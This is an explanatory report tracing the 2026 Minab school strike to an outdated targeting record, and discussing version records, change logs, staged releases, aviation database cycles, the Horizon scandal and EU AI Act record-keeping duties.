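Noticing an outdated record does little good if the correction never reaches the people who use the record. In 2019 a US intelligence analyst noticed changes at a site in Minab, a city in southern Iran. American files listed the site as a naval facility, but it had become an elementary school. The analyst entered a remark in a digital tool, but the tool was not connected to the database the military uses to develop targets, and nobody changed the entry there. On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, American missiles hit the school during morning lessons.

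### Sources and casualty figures

The Pentagon investigated the strike but had not published its findings as of November 26, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Most of the public evidence about the causes therefore comes from officials who spoke to journalists anonymously.

Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command (Centcom), the headquarters running the war, ordered the inquiry and appointed an Air Force general from outside the command. Cohen's CNN story, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, reported that Centcom received the findings in April and was still holding them in July. One official said the delay was because the failures went back years and needed further study. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported another reason,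 that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told Pentagon staff they wanted to wait until after the elections. A draft defense bill in the House would require the Pentagon to hand over the report within 30 days of completing it, but this may not achieve much while the Pentagon describes the inquiry as ongoing.

The US government hasn't publicly accepted responsibility. President Trump first blamed Iran. In July he said he doubted anyone would ever be able to say what happened, though he said old intelligence might have played a part. But The New York Times (2026) reported on March 11 that the military's preliminary findings put the blame on the United States, the only country in the war that uses Tomahawk missiles.

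Dozens of outlets have since described the causes, but most of the detail comes from the *Times*, Bloomberg and CNN. Articles that only repeat their reporting are not additional evidence.

The casualty figures differ too. The investigative outlet Drop Site News counted at least 156 dead, including 120 children and 26 teachers, according to WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026). Amnesty International also gives 156 dead, including 120 children. Bloomberg reported more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 teachers dead, according to Aydogan (2026) of the Turkish news agency Anadolu. Iranian officials gave the *Times* a total of at least 175.

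### How the record went out of date

The military label was once correct. The school building originally belonged to a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. The IRGC's navy still uses buildings on the same block. Satellite images reviewed by the *Times* show that a fence went up between the school and the base between 2013 and 2016. The watchtowers near the building disappeared, three public entrances opened, a sports field appeared on the asphalt, and the walls were painted blue and pink. A *Washington Post* analysis, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), dates the dividing wall to 2015 and the separate entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016.

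The school had had an online presence for years, and Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. But the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplies Centcom with target information, still labeled the building as military when it passed the data on.

The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike*, a Bloomberg story from June, gives the fullest account of the lost correction. It reports the 2019 remark and adds that analysts reviewed the same building several more times in later years, but nobody updated the targeting database. The *Times* had separately reported that an analyst recognised the building as a probable school and told one other person. It isn't clear how explicit the written remark was. Bloomberg's sources describe a comment about changes at the site, while a U.S. Senate (2026) letter from 25 senators,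 which relies on press reports, describes a note that the site seemed to have become a school. If the remark only mentioned a physical change, such as a new wall, a later reader would have had to work out what that change meant.

The old label stayed in the Modernized Integrated Database, or MIDB, which dates from the 1980s and often has to be updated by hand. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that MIDB had "long-standing deficiencies" and couldn't meet current needs. Its replacement, the more automated MARS, is years behind schedule. The military now uses both, but MIDB is still the authoritative source, according to a Pentagon document revised in April 2026. At least two of the systems analysts use to record remarks about satellite images have historically not been linked to MIDB.

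MIDB also holds the military's no-strike lists, so one uncorrected entry can put a school among the possible targets and keep it off the no-strike lists.

Targeting data had gone out of date before Minab. In the mid-2010s, some of the data for Syria turned out to be 10 or 20 years old, and staff worked double shifts to update it by hand. A similar effort for several thousand targets in North Korea began in 2017, and the critical ones alone took more than a year. Iran's navy had never been a priority for the DIA, which concentrated on Iran's missiles and on China and North Korea. According to CNN's sources, analysts updating Iranian records before the war started with mobile and more threatening sites and didn't get through the rest. Starting with the sites that move most often makes sense, although a building's record can also go out of date, and an error there can be just as deadly.

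The reported age of the satellite images seems to conflict with what they reportedly showed. According to the *Times*, targeting officials used images that nobody had updated in seven years, which would date them to about 2019. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, a summary of a Bloomberg investigation from September, adds that these images didn't show the school. Yet it also describes a commercial image from 2018 that showed painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. Either the officials' images were older than reported, or they showed the changes and nobody recognised them. If nobody recognised the changes, newer images alone might not have helped.

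### The warnings that commanders set aside

Three people told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform had built-in alerts prompting users to re-verify old information, and that senior commanders set these aside to move quickly. Two of the three people cited "expediency" and said the decision contributed directly to the strike. Actualno's *Ударът по училище в Иран със стотици убити деца*, a Bulgarian summary of the CNN report, mentions that a senior officer had to approve adding such a site to the strike list, so the process already included a human safeguard.

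The alerts showed only that a record was old, and CNN's sources said that much of the intelligence behind the opening strikes was more than ten years old. A commander who sees the same warning on much of a list has no particular reason to stop at one entry. The analyst's remark was more informative because it was about this site, but it never reached the commanders.

Still, the alerts were worth acting on. Suppose that only one old record in 1,000 omits a school, and that it takes an hour to compare a site with a recent satellite image and search for it on the web. Checking all 1,000 sites would take 1,000 hours, or five ten-hour days for 20 people. The one-hour figure is a guess, and the North Korean effort went much more slowly, but that effort included collecting new images and other intelligence. Suitable images of Minab were already on sale.

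### What staff expected of Maven

The Maven Smart System is software that combines more than 150 kinds of data to help commanders plan and run operations. It came out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to supply the military with AI tools. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* recounts that Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and that the data company Palantir took its place.

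The school's old record was entered into Maven with those of other potential targets, and the system included the site in its recommended targets for the first day. Officials told Bloomberg that some Centcom staff relied too heavily on the software's AI, expecting it to flag outdated or conflicting intelligence. It remains unclear why they expected this.

Palantir replied that it wasn't responsible for the data in the system or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that no evidence showed its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the data's quality. They added that users often come to understand such tools differently from how the contract describes them.

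Palantir's reply and the officials' account can both be true. If Maven was never supposed to check the age of its data, it could have worked as designed while its users expected it to warn them about old data. After the strike, Palantir added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. This suggests that Maven had nothing equivalent in February, but it doesn't show that the software malfunctioned.

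The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* argues instead that systems of this kind already include functions to flag the age of data and prompt further checks, so the failure lay in not configuring them properly. CNN's account partly supports this, since it reports that alerts existed, but it places them in the databases and the target-development platform. It is unclear whether Maven's users saw them. If they did, they had little excuse for taking the lack of a warning in the software as reassurance.

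No published report claims that an AI chose the school on its own. The New Indian Express's review of the reporting describes a series of checks by intelligence staff, image specialists, lawyers and commanders. Confidence in the military label stayed high throughout. A lawyer who asks whether an IRGC facility is a lawful target can get the correct answer and still miss that the building is a school.

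### Data, software, haste or staffing

Early reports played down the role of AI. Officials told the *Times* in March that new technology was an unlikely cause and that the strike probably reflected a common human error. A week later, Albergotti (2026) argued in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because it can take in far more information than human analysts can, and even an internet search could have turned up the school. In September, Bloomberg's investigation listed over-reliance on AI among the causes.

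These accounts conflict less than they seem to. The label was already out of date by 2016, before Project Maven existed, so the software can't have created the error. Over-reliance could explain only why people failed to catch it ten years later. The same kind of mistake has happened without AI. In 1999 the CIA used outdated maps and wrongly identified the Chinese embassy in Belgrade as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed the CIA had verified the site, and the airstrike killed three people.

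Haste may explain why nobody caught the error in February. The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and Bloomberg's sources said that the collapse of diplomatic talks had left only days to assess and approve them. The senators dispute that excuse because the administration had spent weeks planning the war. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, told Bloomberg that forces responding to an attack may have no time to check their targets, but that here the United States chose when to begin and had picked its targets in advance.

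The staff cuts removed people who might have asked what the building was. The Pentagon's civilian-harm teams helped commanders confirm that targets were military and drew up no-strike lists, according to Michigan Public (2026). Hegseth cut them by about 90 percent, and Centcom's team went from ten people to one. Straight Arrow News cites a ProPublica report that Centcom later refilled a few of the posts for the Iran campaign. No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the Minab site, though the rules didn't require such a review.

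Analysts reviewed the building repeatedly after 2019 without changing its entry. Most of those reviews took place with no war approaching and before Hegseth took office in 2025, so neither haste nor the cuts can explain why the entry went uncorrected in those years. More time in February would have helped only if reviewers had used it to look at something other than the same old record.

The uncorrected record is the best-supported cause. Without it, the strike on the school probably would not have happened, since military experts told Albergotti that a target identified as a school would have come off the list. The evidence that commanders ignored alerts is weaker because it rests on three anonymous sources and one news organisation. Bloomberg had more sources for over-reliance on Maven, but they describe an expectation, and nobody has publicly identified a check that a reviewer skipped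 because of it.

A UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime and that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, according to NDTV and the Hindustan Times. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, written in March before the reports of ignored alerts, called a war-crimes prosecution unlikely on the facts then known. It suggested that a prosecution would probably require commanders to have received a specific warning that the site was misclassified. An alert about the age of a record may not meet that standard, but the analyst's remark might have if anyone had passed it on.

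### Where the chain could have broken

The earliest opportunity to correct the record was in 2019. If the analyst's tool had been linked to MIDB, the remark would have appeared beside the entry almost seven years before the strike. A link might not have been enough, because later reviewers looked at the building and changed nothing. The military would also have needed a rule that keeps a disputed site off every target list until a named person has settled the dispute. In a letter to Hegseth, Kaine (2026) asked what formal procedures exist for reporting such concerns and then reviewing the target.

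Finishing the move to MARS might have helped less than expected. A faster database makes corrections easier to enter, but moving old entries into it doesn't update them. According to Straight Arrow News, the outdated intelligence came from both MIDB and MARS.

The alerts would have been more dependable if they had automatically removed a fixed site from the list unless someone had compared it with a recent image. A commander in too much of a hurry to check a site would then have lost it as a target, whereas a warning can be ignored. This would have kept some genuine military sites out of the first day's strikes, which is a real disadvantage for the attacker, but most buildings would still be there a week later.

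An automated comparison with public maps could have caught the error even in February. It would have used a source that doesn't copy MIDB and warned that a map lists a school at the target's coordinates. That warning is much harder to dismiss than a notice that a file is old. Bloomberg reported in June that the Pentagon had just introduced an AI project along these lines. Of the remedies that involve more AI, this one would most plausibly have saved the children, provided that someone had to act on the result.

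Restoring the civilian-harm team would have improved the odds of catching the outdated record, but not guaranteed it. Ten people reviewing 1,000 targets would have had 100 each, and they too would have needed a source other than MIDB. Telling Maven's users plainly that it didn't check the age of its data would have taken almost no effort and removed a false reason for confidence, but somebody would still have had to do the checking.

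Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent such harm, and so don't get them. He thinks checking the results afterwards matters most. After Minab, the military completed two stages of its usual damage assessment within a week. As of early July it hadn't ordered the third, in which analysts review all the relevant intelligence. A US official told CNN that the independent inquiry was meant to replace that stage. But Centcom let only a handful of officers see information from the inquiry's interviews, according to Cohen's sources, while other commanders were still launching strikes on Iran.

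## How version records and change logs make an answer traceable

After the Minab strike, investigators had to work out why American files still listed a school as a naval facility. Such errors are much easier to trace if a system records, as it gives each answer, what that answer depends on. The record can show why an answer was wrong and who else received the same error, though it doesn't make the answer right.

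### What a record of one answer contains

In the invented benefits case, the assistant told a father on October 5, 2026 that his family didn't qualify for food aid. To explain that answer later, the agency needs eight pieces of information:

| Part of the record | Entry for the father's answer |
|---|---|
| Time | October 5, 2026, 10:42 a.m. |
| Model version | A dated version, not a name such as "latest" |
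| Standing instructions | Version 14, in use since August 3 |
| Rule set | Income table loaded on October 1, 2025 |
| Document versions | Web page on income limits, as edited on October 1, 2026 |
| Index date | October 2, 2026 |
| Memory contents | No notes about this user |
| Tool results | The eligibility calculator received $2,700, applied a limit of $2,680 and returned "does not qualify" |

The agency can store each version of its rules, instructions and web pages once and refer to it by number. It has to copy tool results and memory contents in full, because a live search may return different results later and the user may delete a note. It should also keep the answer itself, because a hosted model can give different answers to identical requests even when nobody has changed it.

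With this record, a supervisor can trace the father's answer in four steps:

1. She sees that the calculator applied a limit of $2,680. The language model only passed on the result, so it didn't make up the refusal.
2. She sees that the web page the assistant read gave the limit as $2,750. USDA's memo confirms that the page is right.
3. She finds that the table dates from October 2025 and that the change log has no later entry. The contractor never updated it.
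4. She searches for every other answer since October 1 that used this table, and finds the families with incomes between the two limits.

The fourth step is the most valuable because most of those families will never complain. It works properly only if the record includes each family's income and housing costs, because the cap on the housing deduction changed on the same day as the limit.

The record also shows that the page and the calculator gave different limits for the same date, a contradiction that software could have detected before the father saw the answer.

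Now suppose the agency keeps only transcripts. On October 12 the contractor notices the old table and replaces it without telling anyone. Two days later the supervisor types in the father's question and gets the answer that he qualifies. She knows the first answer was wrong, but she can't reproduce it to find out why. The table may have been old, the search may have found last year's page, the model may have misread the right page, or the provider may have had a faulty server that morning.

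She also can't tell whom to contact, because that depends on the cause. An old table would have affected every family in the income range, while a misreading by the model may have affected only this one. She will probably apologise to the father and close the case.

### Recording two dates for every fact

An ordinary database forgets its mistakes. When the contractor replaces $2,680 with $2,750, the old figure disappears, along with the evidence that the assistant was still using it on October 5. A *bitemporal* record avoids this by storing two periods for each fact, the time when it held in the world and the time when the system contained it. This is how the income table would look after the contractor's late correction:

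| Limit | Applies from | Applies until | Entered | Withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2,680 | Oct 1, 2025 | No end date | Oct 1, 2025 | Oct 12, 2026 |
| $2,680 | Oct 1, 2025 | Sep 30, 2026 | Oct 12, 2026 | |
| $2,750 | Oct 1, 2026 | Sep 30, 2027 | Oct 12, 2026 | |

The contractor deletes nothing. The first row preserves the system's old, mistaken entry, which gave $2,680 no end date, and the other two rows replace it.

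To look up a limit, the software needs the day the question is about, *v*, and the day the system is answering, *k*. It picks the row where *v* falls between the two "applies" dates and *k* falls on or after the "entered" date and before any "withdrawn" date. If *v* and *k* are both October 5, it picks the first row, which gives a limit of $2,680. If *k* is today instead, it picks the third row, which gives $2,750. Whenever the two lookups return different limits, the system would now correct its earlier answer.

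The assistant can also use this table to answer questions about the past, because the old limit stays in it with its correct dates. If the contractor had entered the new limit in August, with a start date of October 1, the assistant would have begun using it that day without any further change.

Databases have had standard commands for this since 2011, but the method takes more storage and complicates every lookup. It also relies on someone entering the "applies" dates correctly. A language model writing the answer must also use those dates, which small models often fail to do.

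### Hashes, lineage and logs that resist editing

A version number helps only if it always refers to the same content. If the contractor edits the table but leaves its label as "version 7", the record points to a version that no longer exists. A *content hash*, a short code computed from the whole file, reveals such edits. The common SHA-256 function produces a 64-character code for a file of any length. Changing one digit of the table gives a completely different code, and the chance that two different tables share a code by accident is negligible. The agency can store the hash with each answer and later check whether a saved copy of the table is the one the assistant used.

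Hashes also make it easy to compare copies. If Knight Capital had compared the hash of the program on each of its eight servers before the market opened, it would have found the one with the old code. But matching hashes show only that the copies are identical, so eight servers with the same outdated table would pass the check.

*Data lineage* is a record of where each piece of data came from and where it went. For example, a number in USDA's memo goes into the contractor's table and onto the web page. A program copies the page into the search index, and the assistant reads a passage from the index. With these links recorded, the agency can trace a wrong answer back to its source. It can also act without waiting for a wrong answer. When USDA publishes a new memo, the agency can list everything that took a number from the old one, including the table. Lineage uses the same idea as recording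 the reasons for a belief, and both fail when a link isn't recorded, such as when a caseworker copies the limit onto a sticky note.

A change log should also be hard to rewrite. In an *append-only log*, people can add entries but can't edit or remove them, and they correct a mistake by adding another entry. Chaining the entries together with hashes makes tampering visible. If *e*ᵢ is the *i*th entry and *H* is the hash function, the log stores with each entry the code

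*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *e*ᵢ).

Each code depends on the one before it. If someone alters entry 40 in a log of 100, codes 40 to 100 no longer match. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate all of them, so the agency should regularly send the latest code to an outsider, such as its auditor, who would notice the difference.

Version records and change logs don't catch a change that nobody entered, such as the edits that disabled the Boston hospital's lead-test alert. The remedy is to require a log entry before a change can take effect. For example, the assistant could load only tables whose hashes are already in the log.

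### Releasing a change in stages

An operator can use records to explain a bad update afterwards, but can also limit how many people it reaches. In a *staged release*, the operator sends the new version to perhaps 1 percent of users, watches for trouble, then expands to 10 percent and finally to everyone. If something goes wrong, a *rollback* restores the previous version.

Releasing an update to a few devices first can greatly limit the damage if the update is faulty. In July 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows devices, according to *Global outage should make us question the wisdom of AI* (McManus, 2024). If CrowdStrike had started with 1 percent of those devices and stopped there, about 85,000 would have crashed. The Week's *Blackouts* describes a similar failure at Cloudflare, which many websites depend on for security and routing. An important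 file unexpectedly doubled in size and spread across the whole network, and the chief executive at first suspected an attack.

Releasing an update in stages works well for catching faults that show up immediately. A crashed computer is obvious, but an outdated income limit looks normal whether the rollout is 1 percent or 100 percent complete. Some crashes also take a long time to appear, even when an update is installed gradually over months. When Microsoft's email and office services failed in November 2026, the company traced part of the trouble to a "latent defect" in a network fix that it had begun installing over the summer, according to an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?* (2026).

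A staged release is also a deliberate partial update. While it lasts, two families can get different answers on the same morning, so the record of each answer must include the version that produced it.

Rolling back a system can restore outdated facts. Suppose the agency updates everything correctly on October 1, finds an unrelated bug the next day, and restores its backup from September 30. The system would then use the old $2,680 limit again. Knight's rollback failed for a related reason. A safe rollback has to reverse all the parts that changed together but keep any updates that reflect changes in the world.

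### Testing the same questions after every change

To find quieter faults, the agency can use a *regression test*, a fixed set of questions that it repeats after each change. In the earlier example, it had 200. The procedure is simple:

1. Save the answers from the current version.
2. Make the change in a copy of the system and ask the same questions.
3. List every answer that differs.
4. Have someone decide whether each difference is a correction, a new error or only new wording.

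Some answers will differ even without an update. At the rate Chen and colleagues measured for GPT-3.5, 6 to 14 of the agency's 200 answers would differ. Asking each question several times helps separate these differences from changes caused by an update.

The expected answers in a test need validity periods too. If a test still uses the old answer after October 1, it will fail an assistant that has been correctly updated and pass one that still uses last year's table.

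Even a perfect score on 200 random questions doesn't rule out frequent errors. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of getting all 200 right is (1 − *p*)²⁰⁰, which falls below 5 percent only when *p* is above about 1.5 percent. An assistant that gives 1,000 answers a day could pass the test and still make up to 15 errors a day. Choosing the questions carefully improves the test more than adding random ones. Questions about two families, one with an income $10 below the new limit and one $10 above it, test the table better than questions about 50 families with incomes far from the limit.

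### Navigation data that expires every 28 days

Aviation has dealt with expiring data for decades. Airliners carry a database of routes, waypoints and approach procedures. Countries schedule most planned changes to these for shared dates 28 days apart, under a system called AIRAC (Aeronautical Information Regulation and Control). One cycle began on October 1, 2026 and the next on October 29. Publishers distribute the new data beforehand, and the flight computer shows crews the dates when each version is valid.

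An authority that wants to move a waypoint normally holds the change until an AIRAC date, when every aircraft should already have the new version of the navigation database. Urgent changes, such as a runway closure, can't wait, so authorities announce them in separate notices.

Under the UK Civil Aviation Authority's guidance, *AMC2 SPO.GEN.107 Pilot-in-command responsibilities and authority*, crews should also confirm before a flight that the database belongs to the current cycle and contains the routes they need. If the cycle changes during the flight, they should follow a procedure the operator set out in advance. They may use an expired database only under certain conditions.

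These checks matter because an expired database causes no visible fault. The FAA, the American regulator, explains that it "continues to operate normally", so it doesn't count as broken equipment. American rules instead restrict its use, most strictly where an error would be most dangerous. According to Flying's *Can You Fly With Expired GPS Database?*, pilots may not use it for a GPS instrument approach, but they may use it en route if they check the data against a current source.

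Aircraft computers hold two versions of the navigation data so that crews can switch in flight, and *Expiration dates*, from the American pilots' association AOPA, reports that pilots still occasionally select the wrong one. The two can differ in waypoints, distances, altitudes and speed limits. When pilots used paper charts, new ones arrived several days early, and pilots could easily throw away old ones that were still in force.

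Rivas (2007), in *Use of Charts to Validate NAV Database Information*, raised a more basic complaint on behalf of an airline pilots' union. The rules required crews to check the database against charts, but the charts lacked the necessary information, such as latitudes and longitudes. Sometimes a new database failed to load or wasn't available, and sometimes the cycle changed while the aircraft was away from base.

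The AIRAC approach suits facts that somebody decides to change, such as the food-aid limits. An assistant could store both this year's and next year's tables, switch to the new one on October 1, and refuse to make decisions if the newest table had expired. A drug's side effect can be discovered at any time, so a medical system also needs urgent notices.

### Accounts that others could change

The supervisor without records at least knew the assistant had been wrong. In the British Post Office scandal, people who couldn't see or prove such errors went to prison.

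Horizon is the accounting system that Fujitsu supplied to the Post Office. Most branches were run by subpostmasters, self-employed managers whom the Post Office held responsible for missing money. When Horizon showed a cash shortfall at a branch, the Post Office demanded that the subpostmaster make it good, and often prosecuted. For years the Post Office insisted that nobody outside a branch could alter the branch's accounts.

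In December 2019, in a case brought by 555 subpostmasters, the High Court found that Fujitsu staff could insert, edit and delete branch transactions remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge, and had done so. In the older version of Horizon, an inserted transaction could look as if it came from the branch. The judge, Peter Fraser, also found that bugs had caused false shortfalls on many occasions and that the older version was "not remotely robust". For years, the logs of Fujitsu's most powerful accounts recorded when someone had logged on but not what they had changed.

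Bugs probably caused far more of the false shortfalls than remote changes did, but the untraceable changes left subpostmasters with no way to show that someone else had made a suspicious transaction. Ordinary transactions had better records. Fujitsu kept an audit copy of the branch data, but the Post Office often prosecuted people without obtaining it, as the Court of Appeal found in 2021.

The first volume of the public inquiry's report came out in July 2025. About 1,000 people were prosecuted and convicted over the period it covers, according to The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers*. The chairman, Sir Wyn Williams, saw "a real possibility" that 13 suicides were connected to Horizon. He concluded that some senior people at the Post Office knew that the older version of Horizon, replaced in 2010, could make errors. City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs 'maintained fiction'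 on faulty Horizon system* reports that Fujitsu employees also knew about the bugs, and that managers at both organisations "maintained a fiction" that the data were accurate. This volume covers the harm to victims and their compensation, and leaves most questions of blame to a later one. The Cabinet Office's *Post Office (Horizon) Inquiry* (2026), last updated in October, tracks the government's response to the recommendations.

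Reconstructing the facts so long afterwards is slow. Computer Weekly's *Sir Alan Bates questions UK government commitment to Post Office criminal investigation* reports that the police have 111 investigators and eight million documents. The police want to send files to prosecutors by early 2028, but warn that this could take up to five years longer unless they nearly double the team.

A complete log would have given the subpostmasters' lawyers a specific record to demand, and it would have made the claim about remote access much harder to maintain. It wouldn't have prevented the scandal by itself, since people who knew about the faults kept defending the system.

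### What AI companies disclose about versions

A business that builds on a hosted model can keep its own records of rules and documents, but it needs the provider's help to keep records of the model. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest survey of what providers disclose. It scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, using one flagship model from around May 2025 for each company.

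All 13 companies got the point for publishing a change log. Only seven got the point for a *versioning protocol*, a published explanation of how the company names and retires versions. Amazon, DeepSeek, Meta, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI did not. Wan and colleagues point out that without such a protocol, customers may struggle to understand what changed or to make sure they are using the right version. For example, a log entry about an improvement on June 3 doesn't help a customer who can't tell whether an answer came from before or after that change.

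Companies disclose much less about training data, which is the information needed to explain an outdated answer that comes from a model's weights. The 13 companies averaged 15 percent on the five indicators for the data's properties, and eight scored zero. For most models, nobody outside the company can trace such an answer to the documents behind it.

In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the average total fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41. Part of the fall comes from a harder test, since 55 of the indicators were new and others were stricter. But participation also dropped, with 30 percent of the companies contacted agreeing to submit a report, down from 74 percent a year earlier.

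The change-log point is also easy to earn, because a company gets it for having a log even if the log is incomplete. xAI got the point in the same year that Grok was using instructions missing from the published history.

Change log entries vary in usefulness. OpenAI's entry for August 7, 2026 gives the date, the type of change, the affected model names and the endpoint, and describes two new access levels for security specialists. A reader can use it to match a change to a date, but an ordinary customer couldn't tell from it which answers to expect to change.

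Providers are more precise about retirement. OpenAI's *Deprecations* promises at least six months' notice before withdrawing a generally available model and at least three months for specialised variants, unless safety or legal compliance requires less. OpenAI notifies active customers by email. Microsoft's *model retirements* sets a model's earliest retirement date when the model launches. For generally available models, that date is 365 days after launch. It also promises at least 60 days' notice before retirement.

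A pinned version works only until its provider shuts it down. *Deprecation notice*, an OpenAI announcement reposted on its developer forum, lists dated versions that the company planned to shut down on July 23, 2026. One of them, a search model, has March 11, 2025 in its name, so a customer could have used it for about 16 months. After the shutdown, nobody outside OpenAI could rerun it to investigate an old answer, which is another reason to save the answers.

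Customers can at least notice when a model expires. *Cortex model deprecations for May 2026*, from the data company Snowflake, warns that requests naming a retired model will fail after the deadline, and a failed request can't be mistaken for an answer. Together AI gave customers no such sign when it switched to a different model under an old name.

### Choosing between a stable model and a current one

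Since a pinned model's knowledge keeps ageing, its users have to decide how often to switch to a newer one. Suppose a switch costs *K* for testing and repairs, the facts in the model's weights change *r* times a year, and the agency would lose *D* a year if all of them were stale. If it switches every *I* years, the stale share grows from about zero to about *rI*, as long as *rI* is small, and averages *rI*/2. The yearly cost is then

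*K*/*I* + *DrI*/2,

which is lowest when

*I* = √(2*K* / (*Dr*)).

With *K* = $20,000, *D* = $500,000 and *r* = 0.5, the best interval is 0.4 years, or about five months. These amounts are invented, and the formula leaves out how old a model's knowledge already is at release.

The formula suggests that the agency can escape the dilemma by moving the fast-changing facts into dated tables and documents. If the facts it still takes from the model's weights then change only a tenth as often, the best interval rises to about 15 months. The agency can pin the model for stability and keep the tables current, though the provider may retire the model before the agency would choose to switch.

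### What records cost and what they miss

A log entry is most useful when a reader can see from it what the change affects. If a table's limit rises from $2,680 to $2,750, the change affects families between those two figures. But further training shifts billions of a model's weights slightly, and even the provider can't tell from the differences which questions now get a different answer. The customer can use a log entry for new weights only to know when to run the regression test.

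Detailed records also contain private information. The father's entry includes his income and housing costs, and an append-only log is designed to keep them permanently. Replacing the income with its hash gives little protection, because there are only a few thousand plausible monthly incomes and anyone can hash them all and look for a match. A better design keeps personal details in a separate store, with a deletion date, and leaves only a reference in the permanent log. After the deletion, though, the agency can no longer recalculate the father's case. How long it must keep such records is a legal question.

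Providers have a reason to keep some records secret, because a full record of a model's instructions and filters would help people who want to get around them. Security updates carry a similar risk. Google reported in November 2026 that criminals were using language models to take apart security patches and find the holes they close, according to the Los Angeles Times. That makes it harder to justify releasing such patches in stages, because users still waiting for the fix are exposed while attackers study it.

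An operator can do harm by updating too fast as well as too slowly. The same Associated Press story covers a week of failures at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the NSA and others, several of which followed updates. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, said that patching after an alert about the web language PHP had left some systems unable to restart, and that this had happened at the NSA. The NSA itself described the work as "scheduled routine maintenance". The government and the companies found no sign of a cyberattack or of a link between the failures.

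A log does not protect anyone if nobody reads it, as with Knight's warning emails. An agency with eight kinds of component and several suppliers will accumulate far more entries than a supervisor can follow, so software has to check most of them. For example, it can raise an alarm when a table's validity period is about to end and the log contains no replacement.

There is little direct evidence on how much harm change logs prevent. The Transparency Index counts disclosures but doesn't test whether customers of companies with a versioning protocol suffer fewer errors. The aviation rules describe what crews should do, not how many accidents this prevents. Cases such as Horizon have no comparison group. They are also a biased sample, because an error that someone traces and fixes quickly rarely becomes a court case.

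The cases suggest that a log would help most when people know something is wrong but can't find the cause. The harm from a fault grows with the time people take to notice it, find its cause and repair it, and a log mainly shortens the search for the cause. Knight's staff saw the trouble at once but couldn't find the cause, so a clear list of what each server was running could have prevented much of the loss. The hospital took years to notice the fault in its amiodarone alert, then repaired it quickly. Even a perfect log would have made almost no difference there unless it had led someone to test the alert when the drug's code changed.

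## What the law requires about updates, records and human oversight

Most operators of automated systems can decide whether to keep a change log. Legislators have begun to require one where a wrong answer could seriously harm someone. Their rules cover records in some detail and human oversight in general terms, but hardly any directly require operators to replace outdated facts.

### When the EU's AI Act applies

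The heaviest duties in the European Union's 2024 AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems. These include systems listed in Annex III, such as those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, and AI in products that already need an outside safety check, such as many medical devices. The Act gives separate duties to a system's *provider*, who develops it and puts it on the market, and its *deployer*, the organisation that uses it.

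If the agency in the invented benefits case were in an EU country and its contractor had supplied the whole assistant, the assistant would probably count as high-risk, with the contractor as provider and the agency as deployer. The income table without the language model might not be covered, because the Act doesn't apply to programs that only carry out rules people wrote. Many older benefits programs and simple hospital alerts may therefore fall outside the Act, though they go out of date in the same way.

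The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2, 2026. In July the EU postponed them in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. They will now apply from December 2, 2027 to systems in Annex III, and from August 2, 2028 to those in regulated products. The EU's reason was that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Someone harmed by an outdated system in December 2026 can't yet rely on these duties.

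The Act will cover systems already in use on those dates only if their design later changes significantly. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 even if their design doesn't change. A bank's old credit-scoring system could stay outside the Act for as long as the bank doesn't redesign it. Entering new figures probably isn't a design change, but replacing the model might be, so the exemption gives the bank a reason to keep an ageing model.

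### Documentation and logs

*Article 11* of the Act (European Commission online edition) requires the provider to write technical documentation for a high-risk system before releasing it, and to keep the documentation up to date. *Annex IV* lists the contents, including the system's version and its relation to earlier versions, an explanation of how the software components feed into each other, dated and signed test reports, and relevant changes the provider has made over the system's life.

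In the father's case, this documentation could show that the contractor last changed the income table in October 2025. But its main readers are regulators and the bodies that certify products, so the agency's supervisor might never see it. It also covers only the provider's changes, so if the agency edits a web page that the assistant reads, the edit may not appear there.

*Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system, but the Act leaves most of the details to the provider. It lists specific log contents only for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Those logs must record which reference database the system checked its input against. The supervisor would need the same kind of entry to see which table the assistant used, but the Act doesn't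 expressly require it for a benefits system.

*Record-Keeping*, an engineering guide to this article, recommends giving each dataset a unique identifier, which would fill the gap. It also recommends drift detection, which looks for gradual changes in a system's data or behavior. Drift detection would probably miss the outdated table, because the incomes that families report on October 1 look much like those reported the day before.

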